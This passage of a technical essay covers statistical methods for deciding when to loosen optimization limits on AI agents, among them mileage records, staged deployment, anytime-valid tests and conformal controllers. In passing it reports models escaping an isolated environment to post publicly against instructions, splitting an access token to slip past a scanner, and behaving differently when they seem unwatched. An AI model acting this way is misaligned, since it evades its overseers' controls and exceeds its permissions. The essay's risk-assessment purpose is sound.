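| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| That the rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

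Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove an autonomous car is safe by test-driving it before release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, objects that their calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage, although nobody would develop one without good reason to be confident in its safety before it was driven on the road. Its author and colleagues instead calculated how much driving adds to that earlier confidence. They still found that strong safety claims are hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

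Driverless cars have since covered that kind of distance, because customers now pay to ride in them. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from the roughly 220 million that Waymo (2026) had reported for the end of March. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The published figures imply about 3 of these more severe crashes, compared with 58 at the human rate. Showing such a large difference takes far fewer miles than showing the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example.

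The breakdown by city shows why a clean record has to be checked with the e^(−np) test. Waymo had no crash with a serious injury or death in three of its five areas, and it lists a 100% reduction for each.

| Area | Miles driven | Severe crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
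| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles record is very strong evidence that the cars beat the human rate there. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had an equally clean record about one time in seven.

For deaths alone, the evidence is much weaker. Waymo's total is still just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock would require of a record with no deaths, and its most severe category doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities get little or no snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Before releasing a new version of its software, Waymo uses methods other than mileage to decide whether it is safe enough, and it later uses the crash data to check those methods.

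### Why a record can be weaker than its length suggests

A record collected under a tight limit is weaker evidence about a looser one. If an operator raises best-of-N to best-of-M, an action becomes at most M/N times as likely. An action that outscores a fraction u of base draws has a probability proportional to N · u^(N−1) under best-of-N, so the change multiplies its probability by (M/N) · u^(M−N), which is at most M/N. A harm that would occur at rate p under the new limit may therefore have occurred at a rate as low as pN/M under the old one.

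Suppose the company has 100,000 clean decisions at best-of-8, is considering best-of-64, and couldn't accept a harm rate of one in 10,000 at the new limit. A hazard with that rate at best-of-64 could cause harm as rarely as once in 80,000 decisions at best-of-8, in which case the record would be clean 29% of the time. If the company instead applied the one-in-10,000 rate to the old record, it would expect ten harms and wrongly conclude that the clean record almost rules the hazard out. If the harm takes two steps, such as turning off backups and then deleting data, each step could have been eight times rarer at best-of-8, and the record would then be clean 86% of the time. If the looser limit takes the agent into situations that never arose before, the record contains no evidence about them.

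Harms can also come in clusters, which breaks the assumption that decisions are independent. Suppose an agent is safe except on one day in 1,000, when an outside service fails and 1% of the agent's decisions destroy data. The average harm rate is one in 100,000. At 10,000 decisions a day, a bad day causes about 100 harms, but a million decisions take only 100 days, and the chance that none of those days is bad is about 90%. If decisions were independent, the chance of a million without harm would be 0.0045%. American telephone switches, which Littlewood and Strigini cite as an example of complex products with very high reliability, reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

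A model may behave differently when its input suggests that someone is testing or watching it. If only one decision in 100 looks unwatched, a million clean decisions include only 10,000 that test for harms the model would cause only when unwatched. Such cues may matter a lot, since Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package after repeatedly describing a real environment as a simulation. Even ordinary software has no single failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knows how to measure the "stress" at one site in a way that predicts reliability at another.

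### Disasters that end the record

Some harms would end the deployment record. For example, if losing its customers' data would bankrupt a company, anyone still working there will find no such loss in its deployment log.

Philosophers who write about human extinction disagree about how to treat a record like this. One side argues that the observer was bound to see a clean record, because an observer could not exist otherwise. The clean record then has probability 1 under every hypothesis, so the observer learns nothing from it. The other side answers that the observer's survival is part of the evidence. Survival was certain if the hazard was absent and had probability e^(−np) if it was present, so the usual update applies.

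The two views differ on whether to take the observer's existence as given before weighing the evidence. The second view seems right for a company that picked the deployment before knowing how it would turn out. On launch day, its managers could have said that they might be out of business in a year, so their survival is informative. The first view is right about a record picked from among the survivors. An analyst who collects the logs of every company still operating agents will find few ruinous failures, however common they are, because the ruined companies are missing from the sample. Human extinction is the hardest case because nobody outside humanity picked humanity for study, and nobody could compare it with the failures.

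The two views hardly differ for the rarest hazards. After a million clean decisions, belief in a one-in-100-million hazard stays at 50% on one view and falls to 49.75% on the other. For a one-in-100,000 hazard, it stays at 50% on the first view but falls to 0.0045% on the second. An operator who is unsure which view is right can avoid the question by using evidence that a disaster wouldn't have erased, such as rehearsals on a copy of the servers.

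### Near misses

Since waiting for the harm is too slow or too damaging, operators look for substitutes. The most common is the near miss, an event that could have caused the harm but didn't, because of chance or a last safeguard. Suppose the agent tries to delete live data 20 times in 100,000 decisions, and the nightly backup saves the data each time. If the backup fails once in 200 nights, the harm rate is about one in a million decisions, and the company has estimated it without losing any data. A record with no near misses is also more informative than a record with no harm, because near misses are 200 times as common.

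This method works only if the operator knows the conversion rate, the share of near misses that turn into harm, and if that rate stays the same when the system or the limit changes. Waymo's figures show how much it can shift. Among human drivers in the benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 caused a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 severe ones, but there were 3. The probability of seeing so few by chance is less than 1%.

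The cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 15 intersection injury crashes, compared with 404 at the human rate, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Here the human ratio of severe to minor crashes overstated the danger. An agent could just as easily have few minor mishaps and a larger share of severe ones, and a ratio borrowed from engineers would then understate the danger. Near misses also give no warning of a harm that has no milder form.

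### Stress tests

Stress testers make failures more common to see them sooner, then scale the result back to normal conditions. Mechanical engineers can do this because a beam that survives twice its normal load will very probably survive the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software generally lacks this continuity because it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. They therefore regard stress testing more as a way to find bugs than to measure reliability.

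The natural measure of stress for optimization is the number of bits. On a copy of its servers, the company could run the agent at best-of-1,024 instead of best-of-8. A harmful action that scores higher than almost everything else becomes 128 times as likely, so for that kind of harm, 10,000 rehearsals are equivalent to 1.28 million ordinary decisions. The method only works for harms that score highly, because low-scoring actions are almost never chosen. To look for low-scoring harms, the company still has to test the base proposals without amplification. Both tests require the copy to behave like the real servers.

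Fast testing can help too. Butler and Finelli found that if a system handles only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, reaching their one-in-a-billion target takes just 1.32 years of testing. But they point out that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. The result therefore may not apply to an agent that makes a few important decisions a day.

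### Extrapolating from the tail of test results

Testers can estimate the probability of harm in each test situation instead of counting harms, then study how the largest probabilities grow as they test more situations. A language model assigns a probability to any text it might write, so testers can calculate how likely a particular destructive command is without waiting for the model to produce it. They can then use curves from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to extend the pattern to situations rarer than any in the test.

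Suppose the company tests 10,000 repair tickets. The probability of a destructive command exceeds one in a trillion for a tenth of the tickets, one in 10 billion for a hundredth, one in 100 million for a thousandth, and one in a million for a single ticket. Each time the tickets become ten times rarer, the probability rises a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, one ticket in ten million will almost certainly lead to the command, and the average harm rate is about two in ten million per ticket. That is roughly a thousand times the average over the tested tickets, so almost all of the risk comes from tickets the test didn't include.

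That conclusion depends on the shape of the curve beyond the last ticket. If each further tenfold step in rarity raises the probability only tenfold, the average harm rate is more than a hundred times lower. The 10,000 tickets can't distinguish the two cases, because only one ticket lies at the end of the curve. The method also assumes that tickets in use come from the same distribution as the test tickets, and that testers can list the wordings that would cause the harm. It is probably most useful as an early warning. If it predicts an unacceptable rate, the company has a reason to tighten limits long before any harm occurs, but a low predicted rate is a weaker reason to loosen them.

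### An agent that defers when an event has no precedent

All these substitutes need somebody to name the harm. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, instead design an idealized agent that avoids causing events with no precedent, whether or not anyone has thought of them. The agent has a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. It also holds a large collection of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its surroundings respond to actions and what rewards follow. At each step it does the following:

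1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share β of the total, say 95%.
2. For every policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of the kept models predicts. It prefers the policy for which this worst case is best.
3. It estimates what the mentor would achieve, using one world-model and one model of the mentor drawn at random from its beliefs. If this beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

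Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor does it first, or it never happens. Here w is the probability that the agent gives to the true world-model at the start, and c measures how plausible a certain twin of that model is by comparison. Cohen and colleagues used such twins to expose a weakness in imitators, but here the twin protects the operator. The proof goes as follows:

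1. Take the true world-model and make a twin that is identical until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever.
2. Until E happens, the data can't separate the two, so the twin always has c times the probability of the true model.
3. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the kept models. An action that causes E then has a worst case of zero.
4. The agent therefore chooses some other action. If every action has a worst case of zero, it defers to the mentor.

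The twin also shows why this agent never becomes less cautious about E after a quiet period. A clean record of any length has the same probability under both models, so the factor that replaces e^(−np) is exactly 1.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Pessimism doesn't reduce performance on familiar work, because all the models the agent keeps end up making the same predictions about it.

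The theorem can require a very high β. If the true model starts with a probability of 1%, and an event is complicated enough to make its twin 1,000 times less probable, β has to be 99.99999% to keep the chance of failure at 1%. The agent must then consider a vast range of unlikely worlds at every step. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w by letting the mentor act alone for a while first. But the calculation is intractable except for very simple collections of models, and they offer the design as inspiration for practical approximations. Their performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor. The true world must also be in the agent's collection, and a program must be able to recognise E within the same limits on time and memory that apply to the world-models.

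The mentor also has to be trustworthy, because the guarantee covers only the agent's actions. Once the mentor has caused E and the reward continues, the observations contradict the twin, and the protection against E is lost. For example, if an engineer restarts the main database during a backup and no harm follows, the guarantee no longer prevents the agent from doing the same.

Pessimism also doesn't keep the agent close to the mentor in general. Cohen and Hutter give the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, where heads gives twice the reward. However pessimistic the agent is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time, so an observer can eventually tell it apart from the mentor. A limit of 6.6 bits over the whole run would stop this drift, because choosing heads with certainty uses 1 bit each time and the agent could do so only six times. The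 limit in bits keeps rare events rare, and the pessimistic rule applies to events that have never happened, so the two could in principle be used together.

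## Loosening in stages, with the test fixed beforehand

An operator who can't prove in advance that a looser limit is safe can still loosen the limit a little, watch the results, and then decide on the next step. AI companies and makers of driverless cars both work this way. Whether the practice is sound depends on how much the operator can learn from each stage, and on whether the operator sets the test before seeing the results.

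### Learning from limited use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the practice iterative deployment. The company used to expect AGI, an AI system that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with far more caution than their abilities deserved, so OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and people can learn how to make each one safe by using the one before. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

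Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the post subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). For an optimization budget, the burden of proof decides what happens when the record is too short to show anything. The limit will loosen after such a record if the rule is to loosen it unless somebody shows a danger, but will stay the same if loosening requires evidence of safety.

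OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of the practice. OpenAI had allowed limited, monitored internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that earlier tests had not caught. In one case it was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for a public post on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and posted there too. In another, a scanner blocked an access token, and the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program ran.

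OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

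This is good evidence that limited use reveals failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that restoring access was safe, because OpenAI replayed only a few situations, all of them known failures, and the post gives no failure rate that would have kept the model offline.

### How far a clean record justifies growth

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how quickly an operator can expand based on a record without accidents. Their main example is autonomous vehicles. They ask how much further a fleet can drive with, say, 95% confidence that it will have no mishap, rather than trying to prove an extremely low accident rate. They call this distance the confidence horizon.

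Their model makes three assumptions:

1. Each trip is an independent trial with the same unknown probability of a mishap.
2. Before the driving starts, assessors have some confidence P that this probability is exactly zero.
3. Neither the vehicle nor the way people use it changes.

Suppose the fleet has a clean record and the operator plans k times as much driving again. As in the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier, put all of the remaining 1 − P on a single mishap rate, and let x be the chance that a fleet with that rate would have come through the past driving without a mishap. The probability of a clean future is then

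[P + (1 − P) · x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P) · x].

The method uses the x that makes this probability lowest. With P = 90% and k = 5, that x is 0.69, which gives a probability of 94%. This worst case is a fleet that had a 69% chance of passing so far and has only a 16% chance of passing the next stretch.

The table shows the confidence P that assessors need at the start, for three levels of confidence in a clean future.

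| Future driving, as a multiple of past driving | For 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A record supports a modest extension fairly well. For a hundredfold extension it adds next to nothing, much as in Littlewood and Strigini's example.

Fleet growth shortens the horizon in calendar time. At k = 5, two clean months give a fleet of constant size a horizon of ten more months. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the horizon is only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the clean period, or about 1.45 times. A second identical factory that opens after five years immediately cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 5.8. If a company runs 5 vehicles for two years and then adds 10 a month, the horizon drops to 10 months. Adding only 3 a month for the first year keeps it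 above 15 months. The vendor of an AI agent could plan its number of customers in the same way, so that the horizon always leaves time to react.

A single mishap eliminates all confidence that the mishap rate is zero. Bishop and colleagues think that's reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a serious warning, but even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have one. They think substantial confidence in a zero rate is plausible for simple vehicles in mines or factories, but not for consumer cars that rely on machine learning, for which they suggest confidence in a very low rate instead. Frequent upgrades violate the third assumption.

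*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk to safety engineers, objects that this kind of reasoning exposes road users to undue risk, as do phased releases of updates. It recommends building up the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, instead of the mileage. The objection is partly right. Over a given number of miles, releasing in stages doesn't make the first crash less likely, but it limits how many follow because the company can stop while the fleet is small. Stages therefore don't protect against a harm that must not happen even once. The method also relies heavily on P, the judgment assessors make before the driving starts. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, themselves cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such judgments can fail.

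### Carrying evidence over to a looser limit

A company that loosens an optimization budget changes the system, so the old record no longer describes the system it is running. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have shown how to carry a vehicle's safety record across a change, assuming the change was an improvement. Loosening is more likely to make the system worse, but an operator knows the size of the worst effect.

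Moving a quantilizer from the top fraction q of base actions to the top q/2 adds one bit of optimization. The remaining actions go from 1/q to 2/q times their base probability, and all others have probability zero. No action becomes more than twice as likely, so the harm rate at most doubles. Doubling N in best-of-N also at most doubles the harm rate, by the M/N bound from the previous section. Both results require that the base distribution and the score stay the same when the limit is loosened.

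If n decisions at 3 bits cause no harm, then by the rule of three the harm rate at 3 bits is at most 3/n, with 95% confidence. One more bit can at most double that rate, so the rate at 4 bits is at most 6/n. If the server company wants to allow 4 bits only at a harm rate of 8 in a million or less, it first needs 750,000 harmless decisions at 3 bits.

Larger increases in the limit need longer records, because a clean decision at 3 bits counts as half a decision at 4 bits, a quarter at 5, and half as much again for each further bit. The company needs the equivalent of 375,000 clean decisions at the limit it wants to use. If it moves up one bit at a time, the decisions it makes on the way count for more than decisions at the starting limit.

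| Target | Clean decisions, all at 3 bits | Clean decisions, one bit at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| 5 bits | 1.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 6 bits | 3 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 bits | 48 million | 3 million |

The 5% chance of error applies to the whole sequence of increases. To reach any unacceptable limit, the agent must first pass the test for the lowest unacceptable one, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing that. This assumes that decisions are independent and that the harm rate at each limit stays constant. It also doesn't protect against hazards too rare to show up at any stage.

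The company can't run this test on permanent data loss, because the test needs 750,000 decisions and its 1% limit allows only 1,250 at 3 bits. It has to count near misses instead. If it has an offline backup that fails once in 1,000 restores, whatever the agent does, it can count deletions of live data. At 8 deletions per million decisions, the test would lead to about six restores and a 0.6% chance of permanent loss.

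Rehearsals on a copy of the servers risk no customer data, and the company can run them at 4 bits straight away, so 375,000 are enough. Alternatively, the company can check every proposal that best-of-8 draws. In 750,000 decisions there are six million proposals, and if none is a deletion, the base rate is at most 0.5 in a million. The rate at 4 bits is at most sixteen times that, which is again 8 in a million. The bound on the base rate doesn't depend on the score, so it would still hold under a new one, provided the agent meets the same kinds of jobs.

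### Checking early and starting again

A company that collects 750,000 decisions will want to look at the results before the end. Under the rule of three, early looks don't weaken the test as long as the first harm ends it, but restarting the count after each harm does.

Suppose the true rate of harm is p per decision and the rule requires 3/p clean decisions in a row, so that it ought to reject this rate. Each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−3), or about 5%, so on average 19 attempts fail before one succeeds. Each failed attempt ends in a harm, and harms occur on average once every 1/p decisions, so the expected wait to pass the test is about 19/p decisions.

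For the server company, p is 4 in a million at 3 bits and could become 8 in a million at 4 bits. The restarting counter would approve a rate of 4 in a million after about 4.8 million decisions and 19 deletions. At 8 in a million, approval would take about 50 million decisions and 400 deletions, but it would still come, because a restarting counter approves any harm rate if the operator waits long enough.

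A milder version of the mistake keeps the whole record but recalculates the 95% bound after each harm. The bound requires 750,000 decisions with no harms, about 1.19 million with one, 1.57 million with two and 1.94 million with three. Each threshold is valid for a company that tests only once. A company that tests at each threshold in turn approves an unacceptable rate up to 7.6% of the time after two attempts, 9.4% after three and 10.8% after four.

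### Tests that stay valid at every look

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys a general remedy that treats a test as a bet. A player starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim under test, here that the harm rate is unacceptable, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to the player if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the player's expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks and whenever they stop. Statisticians call this wealth an e-value, or an e-process when they follow it over time. Whitehouse and colleagues' privacy filter uses the same kind of quantity.

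Here the claim is that the agent deletes data at 4 in a million or more at 3 bits. Suppose the company bets that the true rate is 1 in a million. The wealth changes as follows:

- After each clean decision, multiply it by (1 − 1 in a million)/(1 − 4 in a million), which is a gain of about 3 parts in a million.
- After each deletion, multiply it by 1/4, since a deletion is a quarter as likely at the lower rate.
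- Approve the looser limit if the wealth reaches 20.

The rule of three is the extreme case, in which the company bets that the rate is exactly zero. With a clean record, its total reaches 20 after 750,000 decisions, but a single deletion reduces the total to zero permanently. The more moderate bet takes longer to reach 20 with a clean record, but its total stays above zero after a deletion.

| Deletions so far | Rule of three | Moderate bet | Ordinary 95% bound, valid for one look only |
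|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750,000 | 1.00 million | 750,000 |
| 1 | never | 1.46 million | 1.19 million |
| 2 | never | 1.92 million | 1.57 million |
| 3 | never | 2.38 million | 1.94 million |

If the true rate is 1 in a million, approval takes about 1.9 million decisions on average with the moderate bet. If the true rate is 3 in a million, which is barely acceptable, the wealth tends to shrink and the company will probably never get approval. The company has to choose its bet in advance, and a poor choice wastes time but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

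The company can also run one such test for every possible harm rate and keep the rates that no test has yet rejected. These rates form a confidence sequence, a range that, with 95% probability, contains the true rate at every moment. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) notes that such tests stay valid even when earlier results determine what to sample next. That suits an operator who changes limits along the way. A decision at 4 bits updates the same wealth, using the 4-bit threshold of 8 in a million instead of 4 in a million.

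### Choosing N from a log

Loosening is worthwhile only if more selection improves the work. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, try to find the best N from a log of ordinary use, without deploying each candidate N. The log records one answer per prompt from the plain model and whether it was right.

Their method weights each logged answer by the density ratio, so an answer that would be five times as likely under best-of-8 counts five times in an estimate of best-of-8's accuracy. The ratio depends only on how the answer ranks, by score, among fresh answers to the same prompt, so it can be calculated without the model's probabilities. To reduce noise, they also train a model to predict whether an answer is right, and use the weighted log to correct the predictions. The correction is essential because, in their experiments,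 95% intervals from the predictions alone never contained the true accuracy at N = 4 or above.

They then compare two methods of choosing N. The first takes the N with the highest estimated accuracy. The second, more cautious method calculates a lower confidence bound on each N's improvement over N = 1, adjusted for the number of candidates, and takes the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it stays at N = 1.

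The main test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three small language models and two models for scoring answers. For each of 3,973 problems, the researchers stored 512 answers and revealed whether one was correct, as if it came from a log. They let each rule choose N from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256, then measured the accuracy of that choice on 1,319 separate problems. They repeated this 100 times with different logged answers. "Harm" here means that the chosen N was less accurate on the separate problems than N = 1. It doesn't refer to dangerous answers or to the share of problems that got worse.

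| Model and scorer | Highest estimate: how often worse than N = 1 | Average change, in points of accuracy | Cautious rule: how often worse than N = 1 | Average change, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, weaker scorer | 73% | −0.82 | 14% | −0.19 |
| Llama, weaker scorer | 53% | −0.09 | 12% | −0.05 |
| Gemma, weaker scorer | 0% | +4.51 | 0% | +3.98 |
| Qwen, better scorer | 0% | +2.91 | 0% | +2.23 |
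| Llama, better scorer | 0% | +15.07 | 0% | +14.12 |
| Gemma, better scorer | 0% | +22.91 | 0% | +20.57 |

For Qwen with the weaker scorer, N = 1 was the best choice, so any selection hurt performance. Always using best-of-256 lost 1.5 points. A simpler estimator that uses the weighted log without predictions went wrong in 77% of repetitions under the highest-estimate rule and in 1% under the cautious one. With the better scorer, however, the simpler estimator under the cautious rule gained Qwen only 0.38 points instead of 2.57.

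The 14% is also well above the 5% that the cautious rule aims for. The guarantee holds only as the log grows without limit, and little of the data is usable at large N. Schweisthal and colleagues report that the weighted log of 3,973 answers is equivalent to about 25 answers at N = 256 and about 10 at N = 512. When they let the rules choose N = 512 as well, the cautious rule's 14% rose to 33%.

These figures support loosening the limit in small steps. If no two answers tie, a log from best-of-N keeps a fraction (2r − 1)/r² of its value for judging a limit r times as large. The log keeps 75% of its value when the limit rises by one bit (r = 2), 23% when it rises by three bits (r = 8), and less than 1% when it rises by eight bits (r = 256).

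The method is better at estimating average quality than rare harm. A log of 3,973 answers will almost certainly contain no instance of a one-in-a-million harm, so the estimated harm rate would be zero at every N. An operator could use such a log to check whether more selection helps, and use the doubling rule to limit rare harm.

### A written rule

The server company can now write its rule for moving from 3 bits to 4. It should sign the rule before the first decision counts, because a threshold that someone picks after seeing the record gives no guarantee.

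1. Event. A deletion is any command that removes live customer data and forces a restore from the offline backup, or that would have done so if the agent hadn't been working on a copy.
2. Threshold. The company accepts at most 8 deletions per million decisions at 4 bits.
3. Sample. The company keeps the wealth of the moderate bet, and allows 4 bits when it reaches 20. With no deletions, this takes 1.25 million checked decisions at 3 bits, and each deletion adds about 580,000. A rehearsal at 4 bits counts as two decisions. No more than 250,000 of the decisions may be on live servers.
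4. Noticed fraction. The sample sizes assume that reviewers notice 80% of deletions. Every month a separate team hides 50 deletions in the records, and reviewers must find at least 45.
5. Who decides. The team that runs the agent collects the record. A manager outside that team, whose targets don't depend on the agent's output, confirms that it meets the rule. Nobody can approve 4 bits early.
6. What reverses it. The limit returns to 3 bits on the first deletion at 4 bits, if reviewers find fewer than 45 hidden deletions, if monitoring lapses, or if anyone changes the base model, the score, the agent's tools or its kind of work. Any engineer on duty can also tighten the limit without asking.
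7. Trying again. After a deletion, the wealth drops to a quarter and carries on from there. The limit can loosen again when engineers have found the cause and the wealth is at least 20. After a change to the model, score, tools or work, the old record no longer applies, and the wealth restarts at 1.

The 1.25 million comes from dividing the moderate bet's one million by 0.8. The company can meet it with 250,000 live decisions and 500,000 rehearsals at 4 bits. At the highest rate it expects, the live decisions would cause about two restores and a 0.2% chance of permanent loss, which counts against its 1% limit. If reviewers find 45 of 50 hidden deletions, the company can be 95% confident that they notice at least 80% of similar deletions, though the share may be lower for deletions that an agent disguises.

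Each time the company restarts the test after a model change, it risks another false approval. Four such tests a year, each with a 5% chance of error, could produce at least one false approval in about 19% of years. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, the company should require a wealth of 80 instead of 20, which takes about 1.8 million clean decisions.

The rule requires over a million decisions before loosening but only one event before tightening. One reason is that a wrong loosening can do much more harm than a right one does good. Suppose it harms the company 99 times as much as a right one benefits it. The company should then loosen only when it is at least 99% sure that the rate is acceptable, and it may be barely that sure when it does. One deletion that is four times as likely at an unacceptable rate as at an acceptable one then raises the doubt from 1% to about 4%, which is above the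 1% limit. A second reason is that a deletion is far more informative than a clean decision. In the moderate bet, it takes about 460,000 clean decisions at 3 bits to offset one deletion.

Tightening after a single event will often be a false alarm. If the true rate at 4 bits is 2 in a million, the limit will tighten needlessly about once every 500,000 decisions. The loss is modest, because going from best-of-16 to best-of-8 lowers the average pick from about the 94th percentile of base scores to the 89th until the company completes its checks.

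Tightening can also make a harm more common. If the score had been filtering out deletions, weaker selection would let more through, so the company should check how the deletion ranked among the agent's proposals. If it ranked near the bottom, a lower limit won't help, and the company should stop the agent until engineers find the cause.

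## Letting a controller adjust the limit after every outcome

The server company's written rule requires over a million decisions before the limit can loosen. A controller instead adjusts the limit slightly after every outcome, tightening it after a failure and loosening it after a success. Teams that run large online services have used a cruder version for years.

### Error budgets in software operations

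These teams set a reliability target and treat the remainder as an allowance for failure. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a Google template, defines this error budget as 1 minus the target. A service with a 99.9% availability target can fail for 43.2 minutes in 30 days, or on 1,000 requests in every million. While the service meets its target, the team releases new versions as usual. If the service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. According to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so halting them removes the largest source of failures.

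Teams differ in how quickly they stop releases. In one policy Google Cloud describes, engineers first get an alert, then ask the developers for help, and block releases only when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

Unlike the filters described earlier, an error budget refills. Under Thurgood's policy, a failure stops counting after four weeks. Four weeks at 99.9% allow 40.3 minutes of failure, so a service that goes down for 40 minutes once every 30 days always complies. That is reasonable for a mobile game, but lost customer data stays lost after the failure stops counting. Besides error budgets, Google's reliability engineers have adopted STAMP, a framework that uses systems theory to analyse how accidents happen, according to an article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals.

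### A rule that updates after each decision

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, replace the on-off switch with a number, λ, that changes after every decision. "Conformal" methods use past errors to set a threshold, with few assumptions about where the data come from. Here λ measures caution. After each decision, the operator gives the outcome a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 (failure) and updates λ:

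new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α).

The target failure rate is α, and η sets the size of the steps. With α at 1% and η at 0.3, a failure adds 0.297 and each safe step removes 0.003, so 99 safe steps undo one failure. (Lekeufack and colleagues use the opposite sign, so that a high λ means boldness.)

The rule works only if enough caution actually prevents failures. Lekeufack and colleagues call a system "eventually safe" if there is some level λ_safe such that, whenever λ stays at or above it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α. This has to hold whatever happens in the world. K allows for systems that respond slowly, such as a robot that needs a few moments to change course. If λ starts no more than η above λ_safe, the average loss over n decisions (for n of at least K) is then at most

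α + [(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + K] / n.

The proof is short:

1. λ is a running tally. After n decisions, it equals its starting value plus η times (total loss − αn). The total loss is therefore αn plus the change in λ divided by η.
2. One decision can raise λ by at most η, so λ can't climb more than Kη above λ_safe without first spending K steps at or above λ_safe.
3. Over those K steps the average loss is at most α, so λ ends no higher than it began. It therefore never exceeds λ_safe + Kη, and putting that value into step 1 gives the bound.

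This bound needs no assumptions about probability and holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary picks, whereas the staged tests described earlier assume independent decisions. But step 1 is only arithmetic, so it holds however good or bad the agent is. After a run of safe steps, the controller keeps lowering λ until failures return or there is no caution left to remove, so it tends to use its whole allowance for failure.

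A controller can also meet its average target and still allow a serious accident. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area among recorded pedestrians, with a target of staying at least two metres from the nearest person on average. With a step size of 100 or more, the robot crossed in 16 to 17.4 seconds without a collision. With a step size of 50, it hit someone, although its average distance from the nearest person was 3.3 metres, because the controller reacted too slowly when people came close. This test used a single recorded scene. The method seems better suited to another of their simulations, in which a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, because a dropped item does little harm. The controller kept failed grasps at or below 5% in that simulation.

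### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply the rule to AI agents that weaker models supervise. They call their method Calibrated Collective Oversight. At each step, the agent has several possible actions and gives each a utility score U. One of the actions is a baseline, a safe default such as deferring to a person. A group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks, also scores every action. If q_i is the score from overseer i, the penalty for an action a is

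Δ(a) = sum over i of |q_i(a) − q_i(baseline)|,

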